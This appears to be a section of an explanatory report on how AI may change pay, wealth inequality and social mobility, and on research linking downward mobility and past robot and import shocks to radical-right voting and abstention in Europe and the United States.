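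To apply this to the whole economy, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 descriptions of work tasks into 38 types. They estimated people's skills from the pay and job changes recorded in an American survey that began in 1979. They then assumed that language models automate part of each type of task, in line with its exposure score. Under that assumption, people in moderately exposed occupations gain on average, while people in highly exposed ones lose.

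In Freund and Mann's model, AI lowers the return to analytical skill and raises the returns to social skill and skilled manual work. High earners tend to have more analytical skill, so low earners gain more than they do. The difference is small, with average pay changes ranging from about −1% to +3% across pay levels. Low earners no longer gain more when the model leaves out changes in the tasks within jobs.

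Some individuals lose far more than these averages. In Freund and Mann's 2025 version, the biggest losers are office staff who chose their occupation because they were good at processing information. In the newer version, some people who lose stay in their jobs because the jobs they would otherwise take have lost value too. The model assumes that everyone has a job. It also assumes that firms can rent any number of machines at a fixed price, so the return on capital cannot rise. Its results therefore describe pay, not total income.

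The ease of changing occupation matters most in a model by the economists Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle, which RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* summarises. If developers can easily become mechanics, they leave software until the two jobs' pay moves closer together, and mechanics bear part of the loss. If they can't, developers bear nearly all of it. In a simple textbook version,

change in relative pay ≈ change in relative demand ÷ (η + θ)

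where η is how strongly employers respond to relative pay and θ is how strongly workers do. If demand for developers falls by 20% relative to demand for mechanics and η is 1, their relative pay falls by 20% when nobody can move (θ = 0), but by only 5% when θ is 3.

Carpena and Galle estimate that if workers can change occupations fairly easily, language models would raise real income by 8.7% overall and by about 9.3% for people who left high school without a diploma. Pay would rise in every occupation, but least for scientific technicians and administrative staff. The estimates rely on an experiment with management consultants. Carpena and Galle scaled the consultants' productivity gains to other occupations according to their exposure to language models, which they call a strong assumption.

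The assumption that workers can move easily between occupations may also be too optimistic for professionals. A displaced lawyer would need years of training to become a doctor, and Song and colleagues found that people leaving declining occupations often entered other declining ones. If workers move less easily, pay could fall in the worst-affected occupations even while the economy as a whole gains, according to RFBerlin's summary.

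Other studies find that AI widens pay gaps, mainly because they assume that AI helps skilled workers instead of replacing them. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (2026), an IMF working paper, finds that high-skilled workers gain most. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), pay rises faster for workers who complement AI than for those it replaces. The pay gap does not depend on the size of each group, so retraining would help the people who retrain without narrowing the gap.

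According to Bove (2026), IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva argues that higher pay at the top could spill over to workers at every income level. Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) at the IMF find a similar spillover from new skills in general, especially in IT and AI. These skills mostly benefit high-skilled workers, but low-skilled workers also gain because high-skilled workers spend more on services. The middle group gains least and may shrink.

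The evidence on actual pay does not settle the disagreement. Base pay in American payroll records has hardly diverged between more and less exposed occupations, and Danish data show no effect on earnings. Jaumotte and colleagues find that job advertisements requiring AI skills offer higher pay, and that employment is lower in exposed occupations where AI adds little to what people do. But advertised pay does not show what existing staff earn, and people with AI skills might have earned more anyway.

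Research on freelance websites shows gaps widening between workers in the same occupation. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research on design contests in which AI displaced less-skilled designers while the best kept getting complex work. The review warns that such studies cover short periods and unusual groups of workers. If the same happened in law or finance, pay could become more equal between professionals and other workers but less equal among professionals.

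### Capital and wealth

In *AI Adoption and Inequality*, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) modelled pay and capital together using a survey of 28,588 British workers. They defined exposed occupations as those with the highest AI scores, which together made up 30% of all hours worked. About 60% of workers near the top of the income distribution were in these occupations, compared with about 15% near the bottom. But high earners also held the most wealth, and more of it in assets such as shares, whose value AI could raise.

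In the model, AI increases the share of tasks that capital can do. Average pay in each group of workers is

pay = (1 − capital's share of tasks) × group's weight in the economy × total output ÷ number of workers

Suppose capital's share of a group's tasks rises from 40% to 50% while total output grows by 10.6%, as it does in the main AI scenario. The group's pay changes by a factor of

(0.5 ÷ 0.6) × 1.106 ≈ 0.92

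Its members lose 8% of their pay, while a group whose tasks do not change gains 10.6%. The main scenario therefore lowers pay at the top and raises it at the bottom. The highest earners still gain overall, because their income from capital grows by more than their pay falls.

The table compares the scenarios with the effect of earlier automation, which mainly replaced routine work. Changes in the Gini coefficient are in hundredths, so −1.73 means a fall of 0.0173.

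| Scenario | Gini for pay | Gini for wealth | Output | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +9.6% | +0.2% |
| AI replaces people in some tasks | −1.73 | +7.18 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI also makes some workers more valuable | −0.22 | +7.16 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| Firms choose how much AI to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +20.7% | −0.5% |

In every scenario, output grows substantially and average pay barely changes. Wealth inequality increases about as much with AI as it did with routine automation, and almost twice as much when firms choose how much AI to adopt. High professional salaries speed up adoption because they give firms more reason to automate.

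These numbers depend on several strong assumptions. The main scenarios assume that AI raises capital's share of income by 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, as much as automation did between 1980 and 2014. The model also assumes that workers cannot change occupation and that nobody becomes unemployed. As the ten-person example shows, unemployment could reverse the narrowing of incomes. Only 10% of households in the model can invest in capital, which helps to concentrate the gains. If pension funds and ordinary savers held more shares, wealth inequality would rise less.

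In the version of their model where firms choose how much AI to adopt, Rockall and colleagues estimate that a 15% tax on capital would lower the wealth Gini by 0.037 but also reduce output by 26.9%, because firms would adopt less AI. That is an unusually large loss for a tax of this size, and it depends on how the model treats adoption and investment.

*AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* finds that a shift in income towards capital favours older households with assets over younger people who live on their pay. Hiring of young workers has also slowed in American occupations exposed to AI, so both changes could hurt them unless they inherit.

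### The Great Gatsby curve

Countries with more income inequality tend to have less relative mobility, a pattern economists call the Great Gatsby curve. If inequality causes the lower mobility, a rise in inequality from AI would make it harder for the next generation to change income rank. However, the correlation could have several other explanations.

Part of the link between inequality and low mobility in the Great Gatsby curve can come from how mobility is measured. The curve usually uses the intergenerational elasticity, which rises when inequality grows from one generation to the next, even if no family changes rank.

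Low mobility can also cause inequality. Suppose a child's log income equals β times the parents' log income plus luck. After many generations, the spread of log incomes settles at

spread = spread of luck ÷ √(1 − β²)

If the spread of luck is 0.7, the spread of incomes is 0.71 when β is 0.2 and 0.81 when β is 0.5. Countries where advantages last longer would then be more unequal even if inequality had no effect on mobility. Something else could also drive both inequality and mobility. Good public schools, for example, could narrow pay gaps and help poor children to rise.

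The short run can also differ from the long run, a distinction that Battiston, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *The Short and Long Run Dynamics of the Great Gatsby Curve*, take as their subject. A simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose pay depends only on skill, and children inherit 40% of their parents' advantage in skill. If the pay gap between skilled and unskilled people grows by half, the elasticity for the first generation to work under the new pay is

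0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6

Their own children face the same pay gap their parents did, so the elasticity returns to 0.4, although inequality is still higher. The elasticity would stay above 0.4 only if richer parents used their money to give their children more skill, or if something else changed how families pass on advantages.

American history doesn't fit a simple rule linking inequality to mobility either. If the rank-rank slope rose once, for people who started work around 1980, and then levelled off, it stayed flat for decades while inequality kept rising.

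AI could also affect mobility differently through pay and through wealth. If it lowers the return to analytical skill by a quarter, the same calculation gives an elasticity of 0.3 for the first generation, so family background would matter less for pay. But parents can still pass wealth, such as shares and houses, directly to their children.

*Wealth Mobility in the United States* (Van Langenhove, 2026) finds a slope of 0.34 to 0.39 between parents' and children's wealth ranks. Wealth mobility has declined across birth cohorts, and only 29% of people change wealth rank meaningfully during their working lives, with most of these changes happening in their thirties. A professional who cannot save in her thirties because her career starts badly may therefore never reach her parents' wealth rank.

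### A richer top or a poorer professional middle

"Rising inequality" could describe very different changes, depending on what AI does and who keeps the gains.

| What AI does | Pay gaps | Gap between owners and others |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts professional pay, and everyone shares the savings | Narrow | Changes little |
| Cuts professional pay, and owners keep the savings | Narrow | Widens |
| Helps senior professionals and displaces juniors | Widen among professionals | Widens if firms keep much of the gain |
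| Leaves displaced professionals without work | Narrow among people with jobs, but the jobless fall behind | Widens if owners keep the savings |
| Displaces clerks more than professionals, as McKinsey's forecast implies | Widen | Widens if owners keep the savings |

The first row is closest to Carpena and Galle's scenario, in which pay rises everywhere, and the second is closest to the IMF's main scenario. The fall in junior hiring looks most like the third row, although base pay has not yet diverged much.

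The Gini coefficient can be the same whether or not professionals lose income. When the owner in the ten-person economy keeps the savings, it rises to 0.33 and each professional loses 30% of her income. It would also reach 0.33 if the nine workers and professionals kept their old pay and the owner's income rose from 160 to 224. People might then resent the owner's wealth, but no professional would have lost a position she had worked for.

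## How downward mobility affects political attitudes and votes

People who end up in lower positions than their upbringing led them to expect are more likely to abstain or vote for a radical party and less likely to vote for an established one, usually by a few percentage points. Nearly all the evidence comes from European surveys that predate generative AI. The evidence is stronger for workers who turn to the radical right than for disappointed graduates, who may also turn left or not vote.

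### Judging a position against an expected one

In the ten-person economy of the previous section, a professional whose pay drops from 100 to 70 still earns 75% more than a worker. She may be more discontented than the worker, because people tend to compare what they have with what they expected. Social scientists call falling short of such expectations relative deprivation.

The British sociologist W. G. Runciman defined relative deprivation in 1966. A person is relatively deprived of something if she lacks it, wants it, sees that others have it (or that she once had it or expected to), and thinks it feasible that she should have it. A law graduate who cannot find legal work meets all four conditions, but a non-lawyer who never wanted to practise law does not.

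In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the political scientist Ted Gurr described a gap between "value expectations", the goods and positions people think they are entitled to, and "value capabilities", those they think they can get and keep. The gap can open when expectations rise, or when capabilities fall while expectations stay the same. Gurr called the second case decremental deprivation. People who trained for a profession before AI took over much of its junior work would be in that position.

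The economist Albert Hirschman explained in 1973 why people often put up with inequality for years. He imagined a driver stuck in a two-lane tunnel, with both lanes heading the same way. When the other lane starts to move, the driver cheers up, because his own turn must be coming. If only the other lane keeps moving, he grows angry, suspects foul play, and may cross the line between the lanes. In this account, other people's gains affect a person in two ways:

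effect of others' gains = envy (negative) + hope for one's own future (positive)

Hope can outweigh envy for a long time, but only while people believe they could be as lucky as the winners. A junior analyst may accept a partner's salary because she expects to become a partner. If the firm stops promoting juniors, she will resent the same salary, even though the Gini coefficient has not changed.

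### Falling short in Germany

To test whether disappointed expectations affect votes, researchers need to know what people expected. Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022), in *Disappointed Expectations*, estimated this from childhood circumstances, using a German survey that follows the same households for many years. They trained a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to predict the status of a person's occupation. The predictors included the father's job, education and status, and the person's own sex, age, school grades at 15 and the place where they grew up. The measure is

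status discordance = predicted status − achieved status

A positive number means the person fell short. The status index combines the typical education and income of each occupation and runs from 16 to 90. Shortfalls were about as common as surpluses, and were more common among men, people without degrees and people who had never left the place where they grew up.

The prediction is only a stand-in for what people hoped for. But the survey also asked some 17-year-olds which career they wanted, and for that small group the gap between that career and the one they got closely matched the predicted gap.

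Kurer and van Staalduinen then compared status discordance with votes in the 2017 German election. The table gives the change, in percentage points, for a typical shortfall (one standard deviation, or 15.5 points) and for one twice as large.

| Outcome | Shortfall of 15.5 points | Shortfall of 31 points |
|---|---|---|
| Did not vote | +1.1 | +2.3 |
| Felt close to no party | +2.2 | +4.3 |
| Voted for the radical left or right | +1.8 | +3.5 |
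| Voted for a mainstream party | −2.7 | −5.5 |

About 14% of the sample voted for a radical party, so an extra 1.8 points is noticeable but not dramatic. Because the estimates hold income and education constant, they leave out the political effect of earning less. In the same model, halving a person's income adds about another 1.1 points to radical voting and 1.4 points to abstention.

The radical parties were the Alternative for Germany (AfD) on the right and Die Linke on the left. People who had fallen short were clearly more likely to vote for the AfD, but the link with Die Linke was weak and imprecise. The centre-right parties lost support among them, while there was no clear pattern for the centre-left.

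Three characteristics affected the response:

- **Gender.** The link with radical voting came mainly from men. Among women it was close to zero for the radical left and too weak to distinguish from zero for the radical right.
- **Education.** A degree greatly weakened the link with the radical right. Graduates who fell short seemed more inclined to the radical left, but this estimate was uncertain.
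- **The father's occupation.** People who fell short of fathers in low- or middle-status jobs tended towards the radical right. Only people with higher-status fathers tended towards the radical left.

Kurer and van Staalduinen caution against exaggerating the differences by family background, which they attribute to what people have lost. The son of a skilled factory worker may want to restore an economy in which such jobs paid well. A doctor's daughter with a degree and a poorly paid job has less reason to want the past back, and may prefer a party that promises to change how the economy rewards people.

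The vote data come from a single election, so they cannot show whether people changed their votes after a disappointment. The main models also leave out the status of a person's current job. Some of the apparent effect of falling short may therefore be the effect of having a low-status job.

### Why falling is hard to separate from being low

The obvious remedy would be to put three things into one regression: the parents' class, the person's own class and the move between them. However, the move is just the difference between the other two:

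mobility = destination − origin

Suppose the true pattern is

support = 2 × origin + 5 × destination

We could equally write it as

support = 5 × origin + 2 × destination + 3 × mobility

Replacing mobility with "destination − origin" in the second equation turns it into the first. Both equations fit any data equally well, so no amount of data can show whether the effect of mobility is 0 or 3.

Downwardly mobile people can appear more left-wing or more right-wing depending on whom they are compared with. *Are the Upwardly-Mobile More Left-Wing?* (Clark and Cotofan, 2024) used British survey data from 1991 to 2008, with prestige scores for each person's job and each parent's job. People with higher-status jobs leaned further right, and so did people with higher-status parents. Compared with others in equally prestigious jobs, therefore, people who had moved down leaned right and people who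 had moved up leaned left. The pattern reverses when people are compared with others whose parents had equally prestigious jobs.

But a displaced professional needs a different comparison. Suppose that a person's lean to the right is 5 × own status + 2 × parents' status, and that status runs from 1 to 3. A woman who falls from 3 to 1 scores

5 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 11

Someone who was always at 1 scores 7, and someone who was always at 3 scores 21. The woman is to the right of her new colleagues and well to the left of the people she grew up with. If AI had kept her out of the profession, she would probably have voted more like the people she grew up with than like those colleagues. Under the pattern Clark and Cotofan found, losing the position would move her towards Labour.

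Clark and Cotofan found the same pattern in American data and suggest that earlier studies contradict each other partly because they control for a person's own status in different ways. Their British measure covers only people in work and the three main parties, so it cannot show whether disappointed people abandon those parties altogether.

### Diagonal reference models

Sociologists have a method for separating the effect of moving from the effects of the two classes. They draw up a table with the parents' class in the rows and the children's in the columns. People who stayed in their parents' class lie on the diagonal, and the method treats their votes as typical of each class. It then asks how far people who moved differ from a weighted average of the two classes they have belonged to. For voting, the model is

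log-odds of a far-right vote = w × (log-odds among those who stayed in the origin class) + (1 − w) × (log-odds among those who stayed in the destination class) + mobility effect + other characteristics

The odds are the chance of voting far right divided by the chance of not doing so. The model uses the data to estimate w, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the class a person came from.

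*Downward Class Mobility and Far-Right Party Support in Western Europe* (Gugushvili, Halikiopoulou and Vlandas, 2025) fitted this model to 65,193 voters in 12 countries, surveyed between 2002 and 2010. It used three classes. The "salariat" consists of managers and professionals, the intermediate class includes higher-level office staff, small business owners and some skilled manual workers, and the working class includes both manual and lower-grade white-collar workers.

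| Parents' class | Own class | Voted far right |
|---|---|---|
| Salariat | Salariat | 2.6% |
| Working class | Working class | 6.1% |
| Salariat | Working class | 6.9% |
| Working class | Salariat | 3.5% |

In their simplest model, w is 0.49. Averaging the log-odds of 2.6% and 6.1% with weights of 0.49 and 0.51 gives a predicted far-right vote of about 4.0% for people who fell from the salariat to the working class. The actual figure is 6.9%. The odds are 0.074 for the actual share and 0.042 for the predicted one, so

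odds ratio = 0.074 ÷ 0.042 ≈ 1.76

Gugushvili and colleagues' own odds ratio, which also adjusts for country and survey year, is 1.75. It fell to 1.55 (margin of error 1.32 to 1.82) after they adjusted for sex, age, education, unemployment and other characteristics. Applied to the 4.0% prediction, the lower ratio implies a far-right vote of about 6.1%.

The result depends on the comparison group. People who fell voted far right only 0.8 percentage points more often than people who had always been working class, but 4.3 points more often than people who had stayed in the salariat. The method also assumes that w is the same for people moving up and down. If people who fell adopted the habits of their new class more fully, so that the new class had a weight of 0.9, the same shares would give an odds ratio of about 1.25.

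Falls of one class, such as from the salariat to the intermediate class, had no effect on average (odds ratio 1.00). A professional's daughter would probably count as working class if she worked in a café and as intermediate if she did skilled office administration. On these results, she would be more likely to vote far right only if she worked in the café. But when Gugushvili and colleagues divided occupations into thirds by status rather than by class, shorter falls also went with more far-right voting.

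Shorter falls were linked to far-right voting in some countries. The link was stronger where upward mobility was common and weaker where many others had also moved down. This fits relative deprivation, in which people resent a fall more when others are rising. However, the effect of the long fall from the salariat to the working class did not change significantly with the national context. If AI caused widespread downward moves, each shorter fall might therefore have less effect than it does now.

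The link between long falls and votes is clearer than the reason for it. People who fell from the salariat to the working class were less satisfied with life and felt less financially secure, but neither feeling predicted far-right voting once the model included class and mobility. Distrust of politicians and hostility to immigration did predict it, but people who had fallen were not significantly more distrustful or hostile. So the study does not show that any of these attitudes connects falling to far-right voting, although its abstract says that dissatisfaction and insecurity mediate the link.

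Only 2.9% of the sample had fallen from the salariat to the working class. If they had all voted like people who stayed in the salariat, the far right's share of the total vote would have been about 0.12 percentage points lower. Gugushvili and colleagues conclude that downward mobility makes people more likely to vote far right but cannot by itself explain the success of far-right parties.

Alan Jacobs and Mark Kayser studied the same question in 11 European countries in *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support* (2025). According to PoliSciData's *Downward Mobility Drives Far‑Right Support Across Europe*, they also separated a person's status from the change in it, and found that moving down made far-right voting more likely while moving up made little or no difference. If professional jobs shrink, this asymmetry is bad for stability, because people moving up would not offset the far-right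 votes gained from people moving down. Their earlier conference paper, *Downward Class Mobility and Far-Right Party Support*, found no similar link with far-left voting, which is some evidence against the idea that disappointed people turn equally to both extremes.

### Losing ground as a class

A person can also lose position without changing class, if the whole class falls behind. One way to measure this is

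positional income = ln( (class income ÷ 10th percentile of income) ÷ (90th percentile ÷ class income) )

Positional income is zero when a class's average income is as far from the poor as from the rich, in ratio terms. It drops when the class falls behind the rich faster than it pulls ahead of the poor. In Sweden, between 2003 and 2019, the incomes of low-skilled service workers rose by 18%, while the 10th percentile of incomes rose by 15% and the 90th by 35%. These workers became better off, but their positional income fell by 0.12.

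Across 23 elections in 11 west European countries between 2008 and 2019, populist radical-right parties won about 14% of votes in classes that had lost ground by a typical amount over five years, and about 11% in classes that had gained by a typical amount. Changes in absolute income made no significant difference, and turnout did not change either. This supports relative deprivation over hardship as an explanation, but the data show only a correlation between falling behind and far-right voting.

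People with a university education did not show this pattern, perhaps because their jobs give them prestige as well as money, which may make income rank less important to them. That could limit the political reaction if AI lowered professional pay relative to the income of owners. But the elections took place when professional work still carried its usual prestige, which AI might reduce along with the pay.

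### Feeling poorer than one's parents

Objective measures of mobility miss people who feel they have moved down even though their occupation suggests otherwise. *Perceived Social Mobility and Populist Attitudes* (Liñeira and Rico, 2025) uses a 2015 survey that asked 15,229 people in nine European countries whether they lived better or worse than their parents had at the same age. The survey also measured populist attitudes, such as the belief that a corrupt elite stands in the way of ordinary people.

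Moving from "much better" to "much worse" raised the populism score by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or about 0.45 standard deviations. These are the two most extreme answers, so most differences between people are much smaller. The link was stronger among older people, the unemployed and people on low incomes, and it disappeared among the 30% with the highest incomes. Kurer and van Staalduinen found a difference between men and women in Germany, but Liñeira and Rico found none, and Gugushvili and colleagues found no significant difference, so the German gap may not hold elsewhere.

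The effect was stronger among more educated people. Among people who thought they lived much better than their parents, the most educated scored 0.22 points lower on populism than the least educated. Among those who thought they lived much worse, the difference was only 0.03. Liñeira and Rico suggest that people who invested in education see the lack of a reward as especially unfair. However, the same survey asked about both living standards and populism, and a gloomy or angry person might give pessimistic answers to both.

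### Expecting to fall

Some voters react to losses they only expect. Im, Wass and colleagues (2022), in *With status decline in sight, voters turn radical right*, asked Finns how their status had changed over the past five years and how they expected it to change over the next five. In the 2018 survey, people who expected a decline were 6.3 percentage points more likely to support the Finns Party, a radical-right party, than people who expected to rise, after controlling for income, education, ideology and views on immigration. That difference is about half the baseline of 12.4%.

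People who said that their status had already declined were not reliably more likely to support the Finns Party. They tended to have the lowest incomes, while those who feared a decline were closer to the middle. A 2020 survey found a similar pattern. This pattern suggests that AI could affect votes well before it affects many jobs, but hearing a party talk of national decline may also make its supporters more pessimistic.

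The political scientist Tarik Abou-Chadi reports in Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* that people at higher risk of unemployment become more likely to support the far right. Having one household member at high risk raises support among both partners. A threat to one person's job could therefore affect the vote of a partner whose own job is safe.

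Im and colleagues argue that fear favours the radical right because frightened people dislike uncertainty and nostalgic parties promise something familiar. But according to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people who face a loss often take gambles they would refuse if they were ahead, so any radical party, left or right, might appeal to them. Finland had no successful radical-left party, so the Finnish surveys could not be used to compare the two explanations.

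Evidence from young adults fits prospect theory better. In a 2016 survey of people aged 18 to 35 in 11 countries, mostly in Europe, those who expected to live worse than their parents were more likely to place themselves on the far left (24%, compared with 17% of otherwise similar people who did not expect this) or the far right (18%, compared with 15%). Respondents were describing their own politics, not reporting votes, but they belong to the age group that AI has affected most so far.

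### Beliefs about mobility and support for redistribution

Disappointed voters could also ask the government to redistribute more income, and Clark and Cotofan summarise two theories of when they would. Roland Bénabou and Efe Ok argued in 2001 that poorer voters may oppose redistribution if they expect that they or their children will one day be richer than most. These hopeful voters are the opposite of the disappointed driver in Hirschman's tunnel, and the theory implies that people who lose hope of rising should want more redistribution. In Thomas Piketty's 1995 theory, family history matters more, because people learn from their family's experience whether effort pays. Those from poorer families tend to stay on the left even after they rise.

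Surveys of actual mobility have had mixed results. One found that people who had out-earned their fathers wanted less redistribution. Another, in former communist countries, found no link between moves in occupational status and support for redistribution.

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers can change the beliefs of randomly chosen people. Alberto Alesina, Stefanie Stantcheva and Edoardo Teso did this in France, Italy, Sweden, Britain and the United States for a 2018 paper, *Intergenerational Mobility and Preferences for Redistribution*. They first asked how likely a child from the poorest fifth of families was to reach the richest fifth. According to Clark and Cotofan, Americans guessed 11.7% on average, above the actual 7.8%, while the British guessed 10%, below the actual 11.4%.

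A random half of the participants then watched short animations with the message that children from poor families rarely become rich. This made participants on the left and the right more pessimistic about mobility. Support for redistribution rose only among those on the left, and mainly for policies that promote equal opportunity, such as spending on education. Alesina and colleagues suggest that people on the right see government as part of the problem, so bad news about mobility does not make them want more government involvement.

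The experiment changed participants' beliefs about society in general but not their finances, and a graduate who cannot pay her rent may react more strongly than someone who has watched a video. Still, the results suggest that the same disappointment could divide professionals politically. Those who already trust government would ask it to do more, and the others might look for someone else to blame.

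Similarly, members of classes that lost ground were slightly more opposed to redistribution. People who feel they are slipping may fear that help for the poor would narrow the gap between them and the poor.

### What a disappointed graduate is likely to do

The best-supported prediction is that graduates who fall short of the status they expected will be less attached to mainstream parties. In Germany, this mismatch, known as status discordance, was associated with lower support for mainstream parties. Across nine countries, people who felt they had fallen in status tended to hold more populist attitudes, particularly if they were educated.

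Her political direction is less certain. She is likely to be further left than similar graduates who succeed, because most studies find that people with less money and lower-status jobs lean left. A move to the radical left is plausible if she comes from a professional family, but the German evidence for it is imprecise, and Jacobs and Kayser found no far-left effect. Such a move also requires a credible radical-left party to vote for.

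She seems less likely to turn to the radical right than a displaced clerk without a degree. She still might, since the people who fell a long way in Gugushvili and colleagues' study came from professional families. In their model, four extra years of education lower the odds of voting far right by about 19%, which offsets nearly half the effect of such a fall. They did not report whether graduates react to a fall differently from others.

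Abstention is also likely to rise slightly, based on the German results for voters in general. Kurer and van Staalduinen did not estimate this effect separately for graduates, who already vote more than most people.

A rough calculation suggests that these individual reactions could decide a close election but would not cause the established parties to collapse. In the German model, 1,000 people who each fall 31 points short would produce about 55 fewer mainstream voters, 35 more radical voters and 23 more abstainers. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by more than a fifth, or roughly one American worker in eight. If all of those workers fell that far and reacted the same way, mainstream parties would lose about 0.7 percentage points. If their incomes also halved, the loss would be about one point.

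The true effect could be larger, because fear and family ties spread discontent beyond the people who lose their positions. It could also be smaller if, as Kurer and van Staalduinen expect, younger generations who grow up with poor prospects lower their expectations, which would narrow the gap between what they hope for and what they get. That adjustment takes time and would be hard for a student halfway through a law degree.

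None of these studies follows the same professionals before and after they lose their jobs, and none covers a decline that affected whole professions within a few years. The closest evidence on sudden losses comes from places where robots or imports removed many jobs at once.

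## How earlier job losses changed politics, and what softened the effect

Since the 1990s, industrial robots and Chinese imports have removed factory jobs from some regions much faster than from others, so researchers can compare how those regions voted afterwards. The hardest-hit places usually moved towards radical-right or Republican candidates, typically by a percentage point or two. Help for displaced workers seems to have weakened this shift, and benefit cuts seem to have strengthened it. But most of the people who lost out had no degree, and many graduates gained from new technology.

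### How researchers isolate the effect of robots

Regions that buy many robots differ from others in wealth, politics and much else, so a simple comparison of their votes proves little. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, used a method that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed for the United States. It starts from the jobs that each region had before robots spread:

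exposure of a region = sum over industries of (industry's share of the region's jobs before robots × new robots per worker in that industry nationwide)

Suppose car makers across a country add 20 robots per 1,000 workers and food firms add 2. A region with 10% of its jobs in cars and 5% in food has an exposure of

0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.1

A region with 1% in cars and 15% in food has an exposure of 0.5.

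Robot purchases can still depend on conditions at home. Firms buy more robots in good times, when voters may be happier with mainstream parties, and this could hide an effect on votes. Anelli and colleagues therefore predicted each region's exposure from robot purchases in the same industries in other countries. Economists call such a stand-in an instrument. Spanish car makers don't buy welding robots because of politics in Bavaria, so the part of Bavaria's exposure that foreign purchases predict should be unrelated to its politics. The effect is then a ratio:

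effect of robots = change in vote per unit of foreign exposure ÷ change in actual exposure per unit of foreign exposure

In the regional estimates, one extra unit of foreign exposure is associated with 0.8 extra units of actual exposure and, by implication, 6.6 extra percentage points for the radical right. Dividing 6.6 by 0.8 gives an effect of 8.3 points per unit of actual exposure. A whole unit is a very large difference between regions, though, and the effect of a typical difference (one standard deviation, or 0.217 units) is 1.8 points.

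The method compares regions of the same country in the same election, so it excludes any effect that all regions share. If robots raised the radical-right vote by 3 points in exposed regions and by 1 point everywhere else, perhaps through news coverage, the estimate would be 2 points. The estimate can also include the effects of other shocks that hit the same industries in several countries at once, as Chinese competition sometimes did.

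### Robots and the radical right in Western Europe

The 1.8-point estimate comes from 83 elections in 14 countries between the early 1990s and 2016, in which radical-right parties won 5.7% of the vote on average. The estimate is about half as large without the instrument.

Regional results cannot show who changed their vote, and a person's current job can mislead. A welder who lost his job to a robot and now cleans a restaurant would appear to be barely exposed. Anelli and colleagues used job patterns from the early 1990s to estimate what work each person would probably have done, given their age, sex, education and region:

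exposure of a person = growth in the country's robots × sum over occupations of (probability of working in the occupation × how easily machines could replace it)

Among about 98,000 voters, one standard deviation more exposure to automation raised the chance of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points when exposure was measured with expert-based scores of how easily machines could do each occupation. The effect was 1.3 points when the scores were based on how workers themselves saw the threat from new technology.

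The gain came from established parties on both sides. The table shows the change, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, using the expert-based scores. "Protectionist" parties are more sceptical of free trade and the European Union than the typical party in their country.

| Type of party | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Protectionist right (includes most radical-right parties) | +2.3 |
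| Protectionist left | +0.4 (could be chance) |
| Pro-trade left | −1.4 |
| Liberal right | −1.4 |

More exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics.

Because the personal score depends on education, it may partly measure values common among people with little schooling. Adjusting for occupational class, general values and views on gay rights reduces the effect from 2.8 to about 2.1 points. This adjustment may go too far, since losing ground economically can itself change people's values. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, found that the link also remains after adjusting for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status and exposure to globalisation.

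People who lose their jobs may react differently from those who only feel threatened. The Brookings Institution describes the political scientist Thomas Kurer's 2020 study of workers in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. People who lost or left routine jobs tended to support left-wing parties but were 6% to 15% more likely to abstain. The workers who moved to the populist right had kept their routine jobs. Similarly, in the Finnish surveys, expecting a decline mattered more than having suffered one.

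The left's small gains are harder to explain, because people in jobs at risk of automation say in surveys that they want the government to do more about inequality. Anelli and colleagues suggest that mainstream parties had moved closer together on welfare, and that voters had less faith in promises of compensation after the financial crisis. They also suggest that radical-right parties offered a general promise of protection and someone to blame. In an experiment they cite, participants who had to choose whom to lay off picked more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a company restructuring.

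Unions had also lost members, and with them much of their power to connect factory workers to left-wing parties. Stanig told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that he and his co-authors suspect this decline is part of the reason the reaction was right-wing. They were still collecting data to test this.

### Robots and imports in American elections

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) asked whether robots decided the 2016 presidential election. They compared the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote from 2012 to 2016 in 3,108 counties with each area's exposure to new robots between 2011 and 2015. The table shows how much more the Republican share rose in a county with high exposure (75th percentile) than in one with low exposure (25th percentile).

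| Method | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No adjustments | 1.3 |
| Adjusting for demographics, industry, offshoring and Chinese imports | 0.8 |
| The same, comparing only counties in the same state | 0.4 |
| The same, predicting exposure from each area's jobs in 1980 | 0.9 |
| The same, predicting exposure from jobs in 1980 and European robots | 4.5 (margin of error −3 to 12) |

The last row is the closest to the European design, but it provides almost no evidence because European purchases barely predict American exposure once the model includes all the adjustments. The F-statistic, a standard measure of an instrument's strength, drops to 1.0, and researchers usually want at least 10. The estimate of 0.9 has a strong instrument but still relies on American robot adoption, so something else that hurt robot-heavy American industries in those years could explain part of it.

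Frey and colleagues used the 0.9 estimate to recalculate the election result. With 10% less exposure to new robots, Donald Trump would have lost Michigan but still won the presidency. With 95% less, he would also have lost Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and Hillary Clinton would have won by 278 electoral votes to 260. But she would have won Pennsylvania by only 0.01 percentage points, so if the effect of robots were a tenth smaller, Trump would have won the state and the presidency.

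The Republican share of the vote can rise without anyone switching parties. In a county with 52 Democratic and 48 Republican voters, it rises to 50% if two Democrats vote Republican or if four stay at home. Chugunova and colleagues found that robots lowered turnout in presidential elections, so abstention may account for part of the swing.

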